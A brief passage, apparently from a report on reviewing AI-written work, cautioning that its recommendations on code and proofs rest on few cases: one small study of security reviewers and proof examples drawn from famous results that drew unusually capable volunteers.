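The recommendations for code and proofs also rest on few cases. The main evidence on code is one small study of security reviewers. The best-documented examples for proofs are famous results that attracted unusually capable volunteers, and an ordinary AI-written proof may get far less attention.
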